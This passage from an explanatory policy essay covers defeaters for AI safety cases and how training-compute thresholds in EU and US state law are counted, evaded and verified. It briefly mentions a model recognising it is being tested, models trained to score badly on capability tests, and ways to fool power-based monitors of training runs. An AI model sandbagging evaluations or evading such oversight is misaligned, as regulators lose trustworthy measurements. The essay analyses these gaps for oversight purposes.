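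Critics can do more if the company states its defeaters, the findings that would make its argument fail. Otherwise a company that gets a bad result can decide afterwards that the result didn't matter. METR asked Anthropic for something close to this when it suggested that future reports identify the evidence that would change the conclusion if it proved wrong. For the virus example, the list might look like this:

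| Assumption | Defeater | When to check again |
|---|---|---|
| The volunteers resemble likely misusers | People with more training try to misuse the chatbot | After any serious report of misuse |
| The comparison group had the right tools | The group lacked a tool that amateurs commonly use | Every year |
| The trial was large enough | The margin of error includes a dangerous improvement | Before release |
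| The chatbot showed its full abilities | Outside testers get much better results from it, or it seems to have recognised the test | When a better testing method appears |
| The public gets the same chatbot | The company retrains it, adds a tool or finds a hole in the safeguards | Before the change, or as soon as somebody finds the hole |

Hong and colleagues' main result would fail the third row if doubling the success rate counted as dangerous, because its margin of error reaches 2.6 times. A company that had written this table in advance couldn't present the result as proof of safety.

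The last column sets expiry conditions, like those that Brundage and colleagues propose for audit findings. It also needs to include what the company will do when a condition is met. For example, the company could promise to keep a new tool out of the public chatbot until it has repeated the relevant tests, and to tighten access if an attacker gets past the safeguards before it can repeat those tests.

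## Reporting the computation used to train AI models

Audits and safety cases both depend on judgements about how a model will behave. The amount of computation used to train a model seems easier to certify, because the number of operations the chips performed is a matter of fact. Several laws therefore rely on compute thresholds.

California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold for their frontier AI laws at 10^26 training operations (single arithmetic steps, such as adding two numbers), according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The heavier duties, such as the Illinois audit, apply only to developers with high revenues. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold poses "systemic risk", and requires the developer to test the model, reduce the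 risks and report serious incidents.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, explains the appeal of thresholds based on training computation. More computation generally produces a more capable model, and a company can estimate the amount before training starts. Outsiders can potentially check the amount without seeing the company's secrets. Training also costs more as computation increases, so a threshold spares small companies, although a 2024 estimate put the cost of 10^25 operations at only about $7 million.

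### Two formulas

The first method uses the design of the model:

*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the computation.

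The second method uses the hardware:

*operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds*

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for language models, because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data.

Suppose an AI developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

*6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25*

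The total of 9.6 × 10^25 operations is 4% below the American threshold. The hardware formula gives the same total for 30,000 chips that each have a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and run at 40% utilisation for 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

Suppose the developer then improves the model with reinforcement learning, which adds 10% to the computation used so far. The total rises to about 1.06 × 10^26, just above the threshold. According to Latham & Watkins, the Illinois definition includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so the developer has to count this added computation too.

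### How much the total can move

Other choices are less clear. Suppose the developer also uses an existing model of the same size to write practice problems with solutions. The model generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best trillion. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the whole batch takes 8 × 10^24 operations, and the part the developer kept accounts for a tenth of that.

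| What the developer counts | Total |
|---|---|
| First phase of training, by the simple formula | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| The same, plus only the synthetic data it kept | 9.7 × 10^25 |
| The same, plus all the synthetic data it generated | 1.04 × 10^26 |
| First phase with a 6% correction for long texts | 1.02 × 10^26 |
| First phase plus reinforcement learning | 1.06 × 10^26 |
| First phase with the correction, reinforcement learning and all synthetic data | 1.19 × 10^26 |

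Erben and colleagues found the 6% difference by comparing the simple formula with a more detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They consider it small, and for most purposes it is, but it would change this developer's legal position.

Utilisation affects the estimate even more. The hardware formula gives 8.4 × 10^25 if utilisation is 35% instead of 40%, and 1.08 × 10^26 if it is 45%. A company can measure its utilisation during training, so this uncertainty mainly affects forecasts and outsiders' estimates. When researchers had to guess some of the inputs, the two methods usually agreed but could differ by up to a factor of two.

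A carbon offset developer earns money from every extra tonne it can claim, while an AI developer gains from a lower count only if it falls below the threshold of 10^26 operations. The temptation to undercount is therefore strongest for companies close to the threshold. Those just under it would deserve the same suspicion as the Chinese rice projects that came in just under their rulebook's size limit. The leading companies, however, will probably exceed the threshold by so much that their choices about how to count hardly matter.

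### What the EU counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) settle many of these questions. They aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

| Counts towards the total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
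| Training earlier models whose parameters go into the new one | Training a parent model that the new one learns to imitate |
| Any other computation that directly adjusts the parameters | Failed experiments, and calculations repeated to save memory |

Counting discarded samples makes sense because the company had to generate them to find the good ones. Erben and colleagues prefer to exclude general-purpose synthetic data, because a company can reuse it for many models and the computation used to generate it is hard to trace. But the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data among the things to count.

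Most of the exclusions are reasonable on their own, but each gives companies a way to lower the reported total. A developer could exclude the compute used to generate its synthetic data by publishing the data, though its rivals could then use it too. When a training run goes wrong, its compute counts if the company restarts from the saved parameters, but is presumably excluded as a failed experiment if the company starts from scratch.

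Companies can use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. A company that estimates 8 × 10^24 operations and notifies nobody may therefore have used as many as 1.04 × 10^25. A wide margin makes sense before training, when nobody knows the final figure, but it is harder to justify afterwards, when the company has its own logs.

### Work that moves outside the count

Compute reporting has its own version of leakage, because work can move outside the count in at least three ways.

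The first is distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 operations to train the larger model and 6 × 10^24 to train the smaller one. The smaller model gains some of the larger model's abilities but stays below the EU threshold, because the larger model's training doesn't count toward the smaller model's total.

The company may still have duties for the parent model. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that EU rules may cover models they never release. Under the Commission's guidelines, this can happen when a company uses a model internally for work that is essential to a product or affects people's rights in the EU. It is arguable whether training a successor counts as such work.

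The second way is to build on somebody else's model. The guidelines generally hold a company responsible for a model it modifies only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. According to Erben and colleagues, about 20% of the computation for DeepSeek-R1 came after the first phase of training, which is a quarter of what the first phase used. Another company could therefore do the same amount of further training on somebody else's model and stay below the one-third threshold.

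The third way is to use less computation in training and more each time somebody uses the model, for instance by having it try a problem many times and choose the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing threshold laws imposes duties based on this kind of computation. The paper suggests that an ability that normally takes 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 with enough extra computation when the model is used. This hundredfold reduction is illustrative, not measured, and probably varies a lot between tasks.

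The extra cost also recurs with every answer, so this method is expensive for a chatbot with millions of users but cheap for somebody who needs a single answer, such as a flaw in a bank's software. Erben and colleagues would keep this computation out of developers' thresholds because the customer often decides how much to use. That is fair to the developer, but the thresholds then don't account for the risk this computation creates.

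### Who checks the figure today

The AI developer does the calculation itself. In the EU, it has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training begins. It reports the total to two significant figures and describes how it calculated it.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). On 24 August, the EU's AI Office sent AI developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission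 expects to rely mainly on discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when discussions fail (CADE, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*).

The Commission lets companies choose which of the two formulas to use, but Erben and colleagues recommend that companies report the results of both so that officials can compare them. This would add little work, because a company that trains a large model already knows its parameters, tokens, chips and hours. The comparison would expose careless mistakes and crude lies, but a company that supplies all the inputs can also choose ones that make the results agree. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation, which is far too loose for checking a developer that reports a figure 4% below the threshold.

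Illinois requires audits only for companies above the threshold, so if a company wrongly classifies itself as below it, no one may ever check its arithmetic. New York's law on hiring tools had the same weakness, because employers decided for themselves whether it covered them.

### Records, registers and meters

Researchers have proposed several checks that don't depend on the developer's word. The maturity ratings below come mainly from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

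| Check | What it could show | Maturity in 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | Chips and hours each customer used | Usable now | Misses companies' own data centres |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who rents enough chips for a large run | Near-term | Customers can split work between providers |
| Registers of chips and large clusters | Who could train a large model | A revoked US order required reports on large clusters | Shows capacity, not use |
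| Power monitoring | Whether a site is probably training a model | Usable now for rough detection | Does not give an exact count |
| Metering on the chip | Operations performed | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

Cloud records are the best place to start. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers use the hardware formula to report each customer's total computation twice a year to the US export control agency or accredited auditors. A carbon auditor who overlooks missing tonnes may win more work. A cloud provider is also paid by the customer it reports on, but it loses money if it bills for fewer chip hours than the customer used. Officials would still have to compare the reports with the bills, because a provider could bill for the correct hours and report fewer.

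This protection disappears when the cloud provider and the AI developer are the same company. European officials would also need help from other governments, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

Chip meters would provide better evidence but would take much longer. Leading chips already count their own operations, but engineers designed those counters to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them through the chip's software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If chipmakers started now, the meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

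Power monitoring has advanced fastest in the past few months. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) put a sensor around a chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. After learning what permitted work looked like, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the short intervals that contained forbidden training, even when Kimpson tried five ways of hiding it. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate monitors on 30,000 chips would produce about 3,400 false alarms an hour, though one alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably.

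The owner can also manipulate the monitor's baseline by secretly training a model during the initial recording. The monitor then classifies training as normal and can miss it later. Some refrigerant plants similarly increased their waste during the years that would set their credit limits. An inspector would therefore need to control what the chips run during the recording.

A power meter on the whole building would be easier to install. Training makes power use rise and fall about once a second as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method that looks for this rhythm in simulated power data. It found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Of eight disguises tested, only extreme variation in the work done at each step hid training for up to 73%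 of five-minute intervals, and the method still caught at least 87% of those runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, this disguise also made training need 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

This is encouraging, since a disguise that doubles the cost of training would deter many companies. But nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could trigger a false alarm. Both experiments also detect only that training is happening. That would help to find undeclared runs, but it cannot distinguish 9.6 × 10^25 operations from 1.06 × 10^26, a distinction the laws require.

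### How far the gas meter comparison goes

Additionality barely applies to compute reporting, because nobody has to estimate how much computation the company would have used otherwise. Estimates of what would have happened without the project are the largest source of error in rainforest and wind credits. In this respect, a secure meter on the chips could work about as well as the flow meters at the refrigerant plants.

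Metering the gas was simpler, though, because every tonne that reached the incinerator counted. A company may use one data centre to train several models, run failed experiments and answer customers' questions in the same week. The legal threshold applies to each model separately, so somebody has to decide which operations count towards which model. Erben and colleagues point out that hardware measurements can't separate the techniques a company used. A meter would reveal that a company had hidden half its chips, but not that it had labelled part of its training as research. To detect the relabelling, an auditor would need the company's internal records, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how companies allocate their computation.

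Operations are also a less meaningful unit than tonnes of gas. A tonne of HFC-23 warms the planet by the same amount whichever factory releases it, but the danger from a model trained with 10^26 operations depends on what the company trained it to do, how good the data and methods were, and who can use it. The Commission recognises this at the low end. Under its guidelines, a model trained only to play chess isn't a general-purpose model even if its training took 10^24 operations.

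The computation used to train a model predicts its general ability fairly well. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models, in which larger training runs produced models that were better at predicting text. Computation is a much less reliable predictor of ability at individual tasks, such as helping someone make a virus, which is closer to what the laws are meant to prevent.

The relationship between computation and ability also changes over time. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 5 × 10^25 in two years, which would put it below the American threshold with no loss of ability.

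### Moving the line, or adding another test

There is no agreement on how much computation to allow in training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements and finds that those with an outright limit set it anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. This thousandfold range partly reflects different aims, since some proposals would stop AI development much earlier than others.

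Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 so that officials can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. A review was among the Commission's priorities for the year (LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026)). A higher threshold would suit a unit with 36 staff, but improving methods are a reason to lower it, because each year a model just below the threshold can do more.

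Critics would replace the threshold. Erben and colleagues discuss Hooker (2024), who argues that smaller models often outperform larger ones and that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 operations has a clear scientific basis. The obvious replacement is a test of what the model can do, which measures ability directly. But nobody can test a model before it exists, tests cover only some abilities, and a company can deliberately train a model to score badly. A threshold based on spending would be harder to apply than one based on operations, because companies could argue about which salaries and experiments to include.

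Other proposals keep a number but change what it measures. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues for including the computation a model uses when answering. This would close one of the gaps, but the developer of a downloadable model can't know how much computation people will use to run it. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by performance, as models no more than a year behind the best. This definition adjusts automatically as AI improves, though somebody has to decide which tests determine the ranking.

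It is probably best to keep the compute threshold as a first filter and add tests for models that fall below it. EU law already allows this, since the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk whatever its training total, and a company above the threshold can argue that its model is less capable than its training total would indicate. The American state laws define a frontier model by computation alone. They could require any developer whose model is within, say, a factor of ten of the threshold to publish its training total under both formulas, list what it left out, and run a standard set of tests for dangerous abilities. A distilled model with unusually high scores would then attract attention even if its developer had counted every operation correctly.
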